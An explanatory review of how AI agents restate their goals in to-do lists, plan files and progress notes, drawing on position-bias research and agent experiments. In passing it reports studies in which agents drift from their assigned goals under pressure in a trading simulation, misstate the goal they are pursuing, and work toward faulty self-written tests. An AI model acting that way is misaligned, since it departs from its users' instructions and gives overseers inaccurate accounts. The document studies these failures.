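# AI agents that restate their own goals in to-do lists, plan files and progress notes

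## How agents write and re-read their own goals

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the results, and repeats this loop until it finishes the task. On long jobs, many agents also write their goals in a to-do list, a plan or a file of progress notes, which they re-read and rewrite as they work. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, described an agent "reciting its objectives" in this way, and recitation is a convenient name for all of these habits.

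Developers adopted recitation to keep agents from losing track of their task. But the agent usually re-reads its own wording of the task rather than the user's, so each re-reading repeats any mistake in that wording.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a button that exports the table on a company's reports page as a spreadsheet. The user also tells the agent to install no new libraries, leave the database structure unchanged, and keep customers' email addresses out of the exported file. The agent looks through the code and writes itself a to-do list. One line mentions the existing libraries and another mentions the database, but none mentions email addresses.

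### The loop and its growing context

The software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final answer, which ends the loop, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

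Anthropic gives a short example for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a user asks it to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests on the first pass and gets three failures, then reads two files on the second. On the third it edits one of those files and reruns the tests, and on the fourth it reports success. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before returning control to the user.

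A model's context is all the text it reads at one step. During a run, new text is mostly added at the end of the context. In Codex, for example, each new prompt is the entire old prompt with something added. Agents are built this way to keep costs down, because a provider can reuse its earlier computation only for the text before the first changed token (a token is a word or part of one). According to Ji, reused input for one Claude model costs a tenth of the ordinary price, and the model in Manus, the agent he helped build, read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote. He therefore advised developers never to alter earlier actions or results.

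The user's request stays near the beginning of the context while source code and error messages accumulate after it. Moving the request closer to the end would mean editing the earlier text, which adds expense, whereas writing the goal out again takes a few dozen tokens.

Codex also labels each message in the prompt with a role to indicate how much weight the model should give it. System and developer messages rank highest, followed by the user's messages and then the model's own. By this ranking, the request about email addresses outranks anything the agent has since written to itself, but only testing can show whether a model still follows the ranking fifty steps later.

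### What compaction removes

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run approaches that limit, most harnesses use compaction, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as summarising the conversation and starting a new context window with the summary. In Claude Code, the model summarises the most important details of the message history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output.

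Early versions of Codex worked similarly, with a summary that the user triggered manually. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically once it passes a set length. Bolin explains that the compacted version includes an encrypted item holding the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users cannot read that item to check which constraints it preserves.

In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic states that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. In the example, the summary would very probably keep "add an export button" but might lose "keep email addresses out of the file". Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which the harness inserts again on every request. Ji objects more generally that any irreversible compression carries risk, because nobody can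 predict which observation will matter ten steps later. Manus removed a web page from the context only if it kept the page's address.

A compaction summary is the model's restatement of the task, so even an agent that has never written a to-do list may be working from its own paraphrase after a few hours.

### To-do lists that the agent rewrites whole

The simplest form of recitation is a tool that stores a list. Google's *Todo tool (`write_todos`)* describes the version in Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. The tool's only argument is the complete list, and each item has a description and a status such as pending or completed. Each call replaces the previous list.

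In the example, the agent's first call might contain five items, with "read the reports page code" in progress. After reading the code, the agent calls the tool again and must write out all five items to change one status. The harness appends that call to the context, so the context now ends with a new copy of the whole list, a few hundred tokens from where the model will write its next action. Google says the benefits are that the user can see progress and the agent is "less likely to lose track of its current goal".

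According to Kilo Code's *update_todo_list*, the coding agent's harness repeats the current to-do list, in the model's own words, as a reminder in later messages, whether or not the agent has changed it. In Kilo Code's sample list for a login system, the list grows from six items to eight as the work proceeds, after the agent adds a password reset and a limit on login attempts.

Tool descriptions encourage this sort of revision. *WRITE_TODOS_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, which the widely used agent library LangChain gives to the model, tells it to add follow-up tasks that it discovers and to delete tasks that are no longer relevant, and the model decides which tasks are relevant. The description doesn't tell the model to copy the user's wording or to compare the list with the request, so omitting the email constraint doesn't break the tool's rules.

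Whether the list survives compaction depends on where the harness stores it. In Everruns' *Task Management*, the list exists only in the conversation history, so a summary can shorten it along with everything else. Claude Code seems to restore the list after compaction, according to Decode Claude's *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, an unofficial analysis.

Rewriting the whole list is becoming less common. Google's *Tracker tools (`tracker_*`)* calls `write_todos` a legacy tool and describes a replacement that keeps each task on disk and updates it separately. Docker's *Todo Tool* also has separate calls to create, update and list tasks, and Anthropic made the same split in Claude Code. With these designs, an agent can tick off one item without repeating the others, and the full list returns to the end of the context only when the agent asks for it. This is a weaker form of recitation,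 though the tools look alike to a user. By November 2026, Anthropic had switched off its task-tracking tools by default for newer models, on the grounds that these models track multi-step work without a written list.

### Plan files that the agent reads from disk

A plan file is a longer document that the agent usually writes before it changes anything. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both have a plan mode for this. The programmer Ronacher (2025) found that a plan in Claude Code is an ordinary text file in a plans folder, with no special structure, and that recurring prompts remind the model not to edit anything else while it writes the plan. In Gemini CLI, the agent submits the finished file through a tool. According to Google, the tool checks that the file exists and has content, then presents it to the user. If the user rejects the plan, the model receives the feedback and tries again.

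A user who reviews the plan may notice that email addresses are missing, but may also miss the omission, since an absent step is harder to spot than a wrong one. Approval also makes it less clear what the user has authorized, because an agent that follows an accepted plan exactly can fairly claim to be doing as it was told.

The text of the plan enters the context when the agent writes the file, and again, as a tool result, each time the agent opens it. If the agent re-reads the plan at step 80, the text appears again at that point in the context, then moves further back as new text is added. In some systems, only the agent can change the plan. In Docker's agent, for example, the host program can read or export a session's plan but cannot change it, so a user who spots a gap in the plan has to tell the agent about it.

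Compaction does not touch the file on disk. Getting its contents back in front of the model is another matter. After compacting, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the files that it has read or edited, and Anthropic specifies that it chooses the most recently modified ones and restores any file over 5,000 tokens as a bare path. A short plan that the agent keeps updating will usually come back under this rule. A plan that it wrote at the start and then left alone could lose its place to five source files. (Decode Claude's analysis suggests that the harness restores some plans by a separate route.)

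Occasionally an agent has only its plan to work from. A developer at PhotoStructure, a maker of photo-library software, complained about an option that Claude Code offered at the end of planning, which cleared the context and started work at once. The agent lost the files it had read and the trade-offs it had discussed, and kept only a plan file that did not always contain what it needed. In the example, such an agent would start writing the export code with no record of the third constraint in its context.

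### Progress notes for the next session

Progress notes are a running record of what the agent has done and learned. Anthropic reports that a Claude model playing the video game Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of game steps, including how many levels a creature had gained towards a target. After each context reset, the model read its notes and resumed playing.

Coding agents use notes to carry work from one session to the next. A new session of Claude Code starts without the history of earlier ones. Anthropic's engineers published a solution in November 2025, and AI Engineer (2026) summarises it from a conference talk. An initializer agent first turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a feature list, a progress file and a code repository. Every later session begins by finding its working directory and reading the progress file. The team stored the feature list in JSON, a rigid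 data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

The agent's notes appear near the beginning of the new session's context, where the user's request would normally be. They survive because they are stored outside the context that the harness discards, but the copy in the new session ages and may itself be compacted unless the agent reopens the file. The agent in the new session never saw the conversation behind the notes, so unless the harness also passes on the user's request, the agent has nothing to check them against.

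Anthropic distinguishes this kind of reset from compaction, in which the same agent continues with a shortened history. A reset gives the model an empty context, but the handoff file must then contain enough for it to continue the work. An Anthropic engineer found resets essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. He stopped using them with Opus 4.5, which mostly did not do this. The same engineer built a planner agent that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It turned one sentence about a retro game maker into a specification with 16 features. He told the planner to leave out fine technical detail because he worried that an error in the specification would cascade into everything built from it.

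### The Manus post

Ji named recitation and gave its usual justification in a post of 18 July 2025. Manus, a general-purpose agent, made about 50 tool calls in a typical task. On complex tasks, it tended to create a file called `todo.md` and rewrite it as the work proceeded, checking off finished items.

Ji presents rewriting the to-do list as a deliberate technique. He argues that a model is liable to drift off topic or forget earlier goals over the course of 50 calls. In his account, rewriting the list puts the overall plan into the model's "recent attention span" and avoids the "lost-in-the-middle" problem, in which models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text.

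The post shows that experienced developers believed in recitation enough to ship it, but it gives no measurements. Ji does not report how often Manus strayed from its task with and without the file, or whether the list still matched the request by the fiftieth call. He presents his lessons as what worked for one product, and Manus later changed this part of its design.

However, Ji also warns that language models imitate whatever pattern fills their context, even when it no longer suits the task. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its context already contained them. His remedy was to vary the wording and format of the record slightly. A to-do list that the agent has copied out thirty times is also a pattern in its context, although Ji does not make this connection.

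### Two hypotheses

An agent's original instruction, restated goal and plan are easy to confuse. In the export example, the original instruction is the user's request as written, with all three constraints. The restated goal is the agent's version, which is to add an export button using existing libraries and without changing the database. The plan lists the steps towards that goal, such as reading the code, writing the export function and running the tests. An agent can still serve the original instruction after changing its plan for good reason, and it can violate the instruction while carrying out its plan perfectly, for example by sending a file of email addresses to the wrong people.

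The first hypothesis is that recitation keeps the agent's attention on the task, and that without it the agent's behaviour moves away from its given goal (goal drift) as the request gets further back in the context. If this is right, agents that keep a list should stay on task better than agents that do not, and the gap should widen as runs get longer. Taking the list away should make an agent perform worse. Repeating the user's exact words late in the context should work at least as well as repeating the agent's paraphrase.

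The second hypothesis is that recitation causes entrenchment, meaning that the agent keeps pursuing its restated goal where that differs from the original instruction. If so, editing the list should change the agent's actions even if the request stays the same. If the user corrects the agent halfway through, the correction should gradually lose its effect unless the list includes it.

Both can be true, and one mechanism could produce both. If text late in the context has more influence on the model, the list should make the agent more likely to follow the two constraints it includes and less likely to follow the one it omits. A single success score would combine these effects. It would also hide how serious the failure was, since tests of the export button would pass.

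A leaked email address does not by itself prove entrenchment, because the agent might have forgotten the third constraint anyway if the request was far back in a long context. Runs in which the agent keeps no list can distinguish the two explanations. If the agent leaks addresses just as often in those runs, the problem is forgetting and the list merely failed to help, but if it leaks fewer, the list made things worse.

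## Why repeating a goal late in the context might help

The theoretical case for recitation is that language models use long inputs unevenly. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from a team at Huawei, makes this case and describes an agent that operates desktop applications through screenshots. Before each call to the model, the harness adds a briefing on the task at the end of the context, then removes it once the model has replied. Like Ji, the team cites the lost-in-the-middle problem and goal drift. Experiments have found both effects, but they do not show that uneven attention causes the drift.

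### How a model divides its attention

A model processes its context through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token draws information from itself and the tokens before it, a step called attention. The layer gives each of those tokens a relevance score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token j has the score s(j), its weight is exp(s(j)) divided by the sum of exp(s(k)) over all the tokens in view. Since the total is fixed, any weight given to new tokens leaves less for the old ones.

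Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the simplest case, an untrained model that gives equal weight to every token in view. At the 600th token, each of the 600 tokens in view gets a weight of 1/600. Suppose the request for an export button is 60 tokens long. It receives 10% of the weight in a context of 600 tokens, but only 0.1% after the agent has read 60,000 tokens of source code and test output. A 60-token restatement anywhere in the context would raise the goal's share to about 0.2%. Dilution is therefore a reason to repeat a goal, but not to repeat it late. After training, however, a model can give a relevant sentence far more than an equal share.

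Position begins to matter when layers are stacked. Information from an early token reaches the last token both directly and through the tokens in between, which have absorbed some of it. A later token has fewer of these indirect routes. For two layers of equal-share attention, Chowdhury's formula gives a token at fraction x of the way through the text an influence of ln(1/x) on the last token, where the average is 1. The influence is 4.6 at one hundredth of the way through, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.1 at nine tenths.

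The end of the text has an advantage because of residual connections. Each layer adds its result to what a token already holds instead of overwriting it, so the last token keeps much of its own content. Combined with the advantage at the start, this produces a U-shaped curve, with influence high at both ends and low in the middle. Chowdhury measured this shape in a 24-layer model with random weights. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) identify a further bias towards the end in models whose position encoding favours recent tokens. Their theory closely matched the measured influence of tokens across 30 combinations of trained models and datasets.

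The U-shape is weaker support for recitation than it first appears. In Chowdhury's untrained model, only the last token has the late advantage, whereas a to-do list may end several hundred tokens before the next action. Training seems to spread the advantage to earlier tokens, but the theory does not determine how far. Influence is also high near the start of the context, where the user's request usually is. A correction that the user sends halfway through a run is more likely to have little influence, because it ends up in the middle. Chowdhury also cautions that his measure of influence does not measure how accurately a model retrieves information, and that training may overcome the bias.

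### Tests of position, from 2023 to 2026

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the input. Models did best when it came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points, at worst to below the 56.1% it scored with no passages at all.

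The curve was different for longer inputs. *HELMET* (2024), a collection of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured the most recent text. With long inputs, they often retrieved a fact better from the middle than from the start. This gives a stronger reason for recitation, because it suggests that a request at the start may become harder to retrieve as the context grows. According to the literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the strength and shape of the effect depend on the model, the length of the context and the task.

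Position now has only a small effect on simple retrieval. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 20-document test in October 2026 with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, against 6.8 for the smallest model they tested. Most models were still slightly less accurate when the answer was in the middle, and letting a model reason before answering reduced this difference further. Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues used random passages as distractors, while Liu and colleagues used passages similar to the question.

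In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a harder task, which was to solve a school maths problem placed among up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. In the same condition, three of the four newer models stayed within four points of their end-position accuracy, and the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length of the text.

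The errors help to explain the difference. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Ordinary news and encyclopedia text did little harm to most of these models. In many of the failures, then, the model seems to have answered the wrong question, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a possible narrower reading of their results. A coding agent's context contains plenty of text that could be mistaken for the current task, including bug reports, comments about unfinished work and completed subtasks.

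### What happens when someone repeats the prompt

Repeating the question helped in some of these tests and made little or no difference in others. Liu and colleagues normally put the question after the data, but in one experiment they also put it before the data. When the task was to look up random codes in a list of 300, this raised the 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from a worst case of 45.6% to a perfect score. It changed little on questions about passages. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question had no effect on three question-answering datasets.

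In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt. Across 70 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose significantly in 47 and fell significantly in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve accuracy, so the added length did not cause the gains. The researchers attribute them to the fact that a token can attend only to earlier tokens. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including parts that originally came later.

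The gain mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because a model's reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the request. They tested models from early 2025 or before, but the point applies even more to current agents, which typically reason before they act. Such an agent may already restate its goal at each step without a list, though in its own words. That would fit Anthropic's decision to turn off its task-tracking tools for newer models.

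Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to recitation. They left the original task in the middle of the context, added a copy at the end, and compared this with putting both copies in the middle. The table gives the accuracy of the four newer models at 8,000 tokens when the surrounding text was unanswered problems.

| Model | At the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
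|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |

A second copy helped more at the end than in the middle, so repetition alone doesn't explain the benefit. With the copy at the end, all nine models scored within four points of their end-position accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested the late copy at 64,000 tokens on four of the older models. It fully restored accuracy in two of them and left the other two 10 and 12 points short, or five and six problems out of 50.

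This is good evidence that a late copy can make a model work on the right task. However, the copy was exact, while an agent's to-do list paraphrases the task. The models also had only one problem to solve, with no earlier actions of their own in the context. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend the late copy as a practical fix, because it changes the task's prominence as well as its position.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

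For agents that act over many steps, the Huawei team cites *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift that Arike, Donoway and colleagues published in May 2025. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as portfolio managers at an imaginary investment firm, Apex Capital. Each step simulated a quarter of a year. The agent received a budget and a list of stocks, looked up their carbon emissions with a tool, and decided what to buy and sell.

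The system prompt stated the system goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The simulation then pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as maximising profit. News articles described rival funds that had dropped their environmental rules and prospered, and a pension fund's director complained about the returns. These messages included no instruction to change the goal. Low-emission stocks grew slowly and high-emission ones grew fast, so no purchase could serve both goals.

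To measure drift, Arike and colleagues calculated the share of the available budget that an agent put into stocks that fitted its system goal. They compared this share with a baseline run, in which the agent started with no holdings and faced no pressure:

Drift score = baseline share − test share (or 0, if the result is negative)

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers ran each condition with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores. Because the formula sets negative differences to zero, chance variation between runs can only push the average up, so very small scores are weak evidence that pressure changed the agent's behavior.

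Over 30 quarters of pressure, an agent given a plain statement of its goal drifted by 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and by 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The researchers then added a few sentences to the system prompt saying that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal, and drift nearly vanished. The new sentences were at the start of the context, as far from the agent's decisions as the old ones, so clearer wording reduced drift without a late reminder.

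The goal-switching setting was harder. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit until the firm managed $5 billion, and then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers decided in advance when the firm would reach that sum, but the agent had to look up the figure and notice for itself that the firm had reached it. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the longest version filled about 91,000 tokens on average. The researchers scored the next ten quarters. They added a second score for drift through inaction, which measured how much of the final portfolio was still in high-emission stocks compared with the baseline.

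Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. The other three agents drifted more as the profit phase grew longer. Their drift came more from failing to sell old stocks than from buying new ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens, when its context was still far from full.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. After 64 quarters, one Claude 3.5 Haiku agent had not forgotten its instructions. It described both phases correctly, including the switch to low emissions, but then reported that it was maximising performance. In another run, stating the goal led GPT-4o to notice its high-emission holdings and recommend selling them, as advocates of recitation would hope. But GPT-4o mini, after a profit phase of only two quarters, described its goal as high returns balanced with sustainability. A to-do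 list with that wording would have preserved the error. The researchers selected these transcripts as illustrations, so they show that these outcomes can happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Distance or imitation

Arike and colleagues ran three ablations to find the cause of the drift. In the first, they tested the effect of distance from the system prompt. They replaced the whole profit phase with one equally long user message that repeated a single token, and kept the pressure in the later phase. If distance caused the drift, the agents should have drifted about as much as before. They drifted much less, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell its old stocks.

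This counts against the simplest version of the distance explanation, in which only the number of intervening tokens matters. It does not rule out competition from similar text, because a repeated token is very easy to ignore. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the surrounding text mattered a great deal. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points when the surrounding text was solved maths problems and none when it was news and encyclopedia articles. The profit phase of a real run is full of text about choosing stocks, which could compete with the goal in the same way.

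The next ablation tested imitation, which the researchers call pattern-matching. They kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with a meaningless sentence. The more of these nonsense replies the context contained, the more the agents drifted. Other evidence also suggests imitation. While designing the simulation, the researchers had to interrupt it about every fifth quarter with a message that no investments were available, to stop agents from repeating the same output. When they emptied the context after the profit phase but left the portfolio in place, drift no longer grew with the length of that phase.

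The nonsense test has a flaw, however, because an agent that copies the meaningless sentence makes no trades and receives the maximum drift score, although it has not taken up another goal. The statistical support is also weak. Arike and colleagues compared each model's drift in this ablation with its drift in the original experiment, and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.89 for failing to sell and between 0.16 and 0.81 for purchases. Each correlation was calculated from five data points, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Most did not, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

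The third ablation swapped the models' transcripts to test whether stronger models stay on course by reminding themselves of the system goal as they work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. When Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's, it bought unsuitable stocks for the first time. Most of the differences were not significant, and Sonnet still did far better than GPT-4o mini with either transcript. An agent's earlier output may therefore affect whether it keeps to its goal, but the choice of model mattered more.

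All four models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to a perfect result, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the simulation to compare future models. A 2026 follow-up found that newer models resist drift far better. The original study is now most useful for separating two possible causes of drift, which have different implications for recitation.

### When a restated goal should help

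If agents lose track of a goal because it is too far back in the context, repeating it should fix the problem. Any accurate copy near the end of the context would work, as long as the agent refreshed it often enough.

If the agent is imitating its own earlier behaviour, a late copy of the goal competes with dozens of examples of that behaviour, and it helps only when it breaks the pattern. Suppose the trading agent had kept a to-do list. An item such as "maximise returns" would have been accurate throughout the profit phase, and by the 64th quarter the context might have held 64 copies of it, all encouraging the agent to continue. An item such as "check whether the firm has reached $5 billion, then sell high-emission stocks" would also have kept a goal in recent view, but it would have specified when to stop.

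The same applies to the export button. Suppose the coding agent has printed complete customer records thirty times to check its database queries. If its to-do list ends with "write the export function", that does nothing to stop it from exporting complete records too. Ending the list with "leave out the email column" would help prevent that, because the agent has not been leaving the column out so far.

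The Huawei team's harness keeps old copies from piling up, but the briefing comes from a separate agent that inspects the machine beforehand, not from the user. Arike and colleagues never gave their agents a list or a reminder, so their results don't measure how much either would have helped. Experiments that do give agents lists or reminders, including one with reminders every five steps, test the idea more directly.

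## Experiments that supply, change or repeat a plan

The largest test of reminders is *From Plan to Action* (Shuyang Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents that fix software bugs eight versions of a plan and analysed 21,120 runs. The scaffold's designers wrote the standard plan and the researchers altered it, so the study can show what happens when a plan is missing, faulty or repeated, but not whether an agent's own wording misleads it. Smaller experiments, starting with StateAct in 2024, had agents write the goal themselves.

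### Eight versions of one plan

The researchers used SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for programming work, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from GitHub. The agent has to resolve each one by changing the program's code.

SWE-agent's system prompt normally contains a four-phase plan, which the scaffold does not enforce. The agent should find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that makes the bug appear (reproduction), edit the code (patching) and test the edit (validation).

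Besides the standard plan, the researchers tried giving the agents no plan, a plan without reproduction and a plan without validation. They also tried adding phases to the plan. In one setting the agent ran the project's existing tests at the beginning and end, and in another it summarised its changes before submitting them. Another setting moved reproduction to after patching. The last kept the standard plan but inserted it into the context again every five steps.

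With the standard plan, Devstral-small fixed 64.8% of the bugs, GPT-5 mini 56.3%, DeepSeek-R1 39.4% and DeepSeek-V3 38.4%.

### Scoring a run against its plan

To measure how closely an agent followed its plan, the researchers turned each run into a sequence of phases and calculated three scores:

- Coverage = plan phases that appear in the run ÷ phases in the plan
- Order = the largest number of plan phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ phases in the plan
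- Fidelity = phases in the plan ÷ distinct phases in the plan and the run combined

Plan compliance is the geometric mean of three scores, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). A perfect run scores 1, and a low score on any one of the three lowers the result.

In one failed run, the agent spent its first four steps trying to reproduce the bug, navigated the code in steps 5 to 7, made its first edit at step 8 and started validation at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. Reproduction, patching and validation come in the planned order but navigation comes too late, so the order score is 3/4. Assuming the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

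Another agent went straight from navigation to patching and then submitted its work. It scored 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order, which gives a compliance of about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers both of these scores, but the formulas don't account for how well an agent carries out each phase. Extra work also lowers compliance, even when it is useful. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider good practice, gets a fidelity of 4/5 and a compliance of 0.93. Devstral-small's average fidelity was 0.80.

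Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear relationship between compliance and success. GPT-5 mini was more compliant in failed runs, but the difference was not significant. It tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so bug difficulty affected both its compliance and its success.

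### Agents without a plan

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they mostly went through the same phases anyway, though GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug. The DeepSeek models tended to go straight from finding the code to editing it, and their drop was larger, especially DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 had also followed the plan least closely when it had one, so a plan can apparently help even an agent that follows it only loosely.

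Each model also fixed some bugs without a plan that it had missed with one, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers excluded tasks with unstable results and read the remaining cases. Commonly, the agent with the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it, while without the plan it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. This looks a little like entrenchment, since the agent kept working towards a faulty target it had set itself. However, the researchers suspect that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training, in which case the plan may only have prevented an agent from using a remembered answer.

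Chance accounts for many of these differences. The researchers ran the standard plan three times, and GPT-5 mini had the same outcome each time on 401 of the 500 tasks, compared with 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. Even runs with identical settings showed statistically significant differences. A change of a few tasks, such as DeepSeek-V3's rise from 191 fixed bugs to 196 when reproduction came after patching, is therefore weak evidence that one plan works better than another.

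Liu and colleagues repeated their comparisons on the stable tasks alone and reached the same conclusions. This removes much but not all of the noise. An agent that fixes a bug one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time, and that bug would then count as a consistent failure.

### Plans with a phase missing

When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests less consistently than with no plan, and their success rates fell notably. This result matters most for to-do lists because the omission seems to have discouraged a step that the models would otherwise have taken on their own.

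If to-do lists have the same effect, the list in the export example could be worse than no list, because it leaves out the constraint on email addresses. The comparison is not exact, though, because when the researchers removed reproduction from the plan, they left no other instruction for it in the prompt. In the export example, the user's request still contains the email constraint.

Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan, though the evidence varies by model. GPT-5 mini did much worse when its plan left out the validation phase, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have corrected. DeepSeek-V3, which often skips validation when not told to do it, did only slightly worse.

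DeepSeek-R1 seems to have been sensitive to any change in the prompt, so its large losses are weak evidence about the quality of the plan. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 tasks. It wrote them as ordinary text, which the scaffold could not run, and the run ended after repeated errors. The same thing happened on 413 tasks when the only change was a request for a summary at the end. A final summary should not make a bug harder to fix, and the other three models' success rates barely changed when they were asked for one.

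So the general claim rests mainly on GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, and on the removal of two phases that both models rely on. A safer claim is that a plan can suppress good habits by leaving them out.

The agents did not follow every change to the plan. When the researchers moved the bug reproduction step after patching, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. Adding a step at the start to run existing tests had little effect on Devstral-small or GPT-5 mini, which already ran such tests, but it made DeepSeek-V3 perform worse. The researchers think the long test output distracted the model from the bug and led it to work on setting up the test environment. If so, this is another case in which competing text in the context harmed performance.

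### The same plan every five steps

Liu and colleagues report that repeating the plan every five steps raised success and reduced departures from the plan. Success also rose on the stable tasks. This is fairly direct support for recitation, because the agent did better when it received the same words again later in the context.

Their compliance scores give much less support to the second claim. The table shows average plan compliance with and without the reminders.

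| Model | Standard plan, bug fixed | Standard plan, not fixed | Reminders, bug fixed | Reminders, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

For three models, compliance rose by at most 0.02. For DeepSeek-R1 it fell, and its unsuccessful runs covered an average of 28% of the planned phases, down from 68%. Malformed tool calls may be the cause here too, because runs that end early cover few phases.

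If reminders worked by keeping agents on the plan, compliance should have risen along with success. They may have helped in some other way, such as by interrupting an agent stuck in a cycle of failed edits. Inserting unrelated text of the same length every five steps would test this, but none of the eight settings included it. The reminders repeated only the general method for fixing bugs, not the bug report, which is the closest thing in these tasks to a user's request.

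The researchers also repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions the models are less likely to have seen. They kept 31 tasks that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. Compliance was 13% lower on average, and the DeepSeek models in particular spent much of their effort on repeated searching and editing without reaching validation. These tasks are less useful for comparing success rates because the way they were selected favors the standard plan.

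### Plans and advice from a stronger model

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, compares reminders with new plans. The experiment again started with SWE-agent and its standard plan. In one condition, a stronger model read the record of the agent's first attempt and wrote a replacement plan, and the agent started over.

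The researchers took this method from Hayashi, Pang and colleagues (2025), who had an agent try to fix a bug, turn that first attempt into a short plan, and then try again. Their paper, *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement*, reports consistent gains on SWE-bench Verified.

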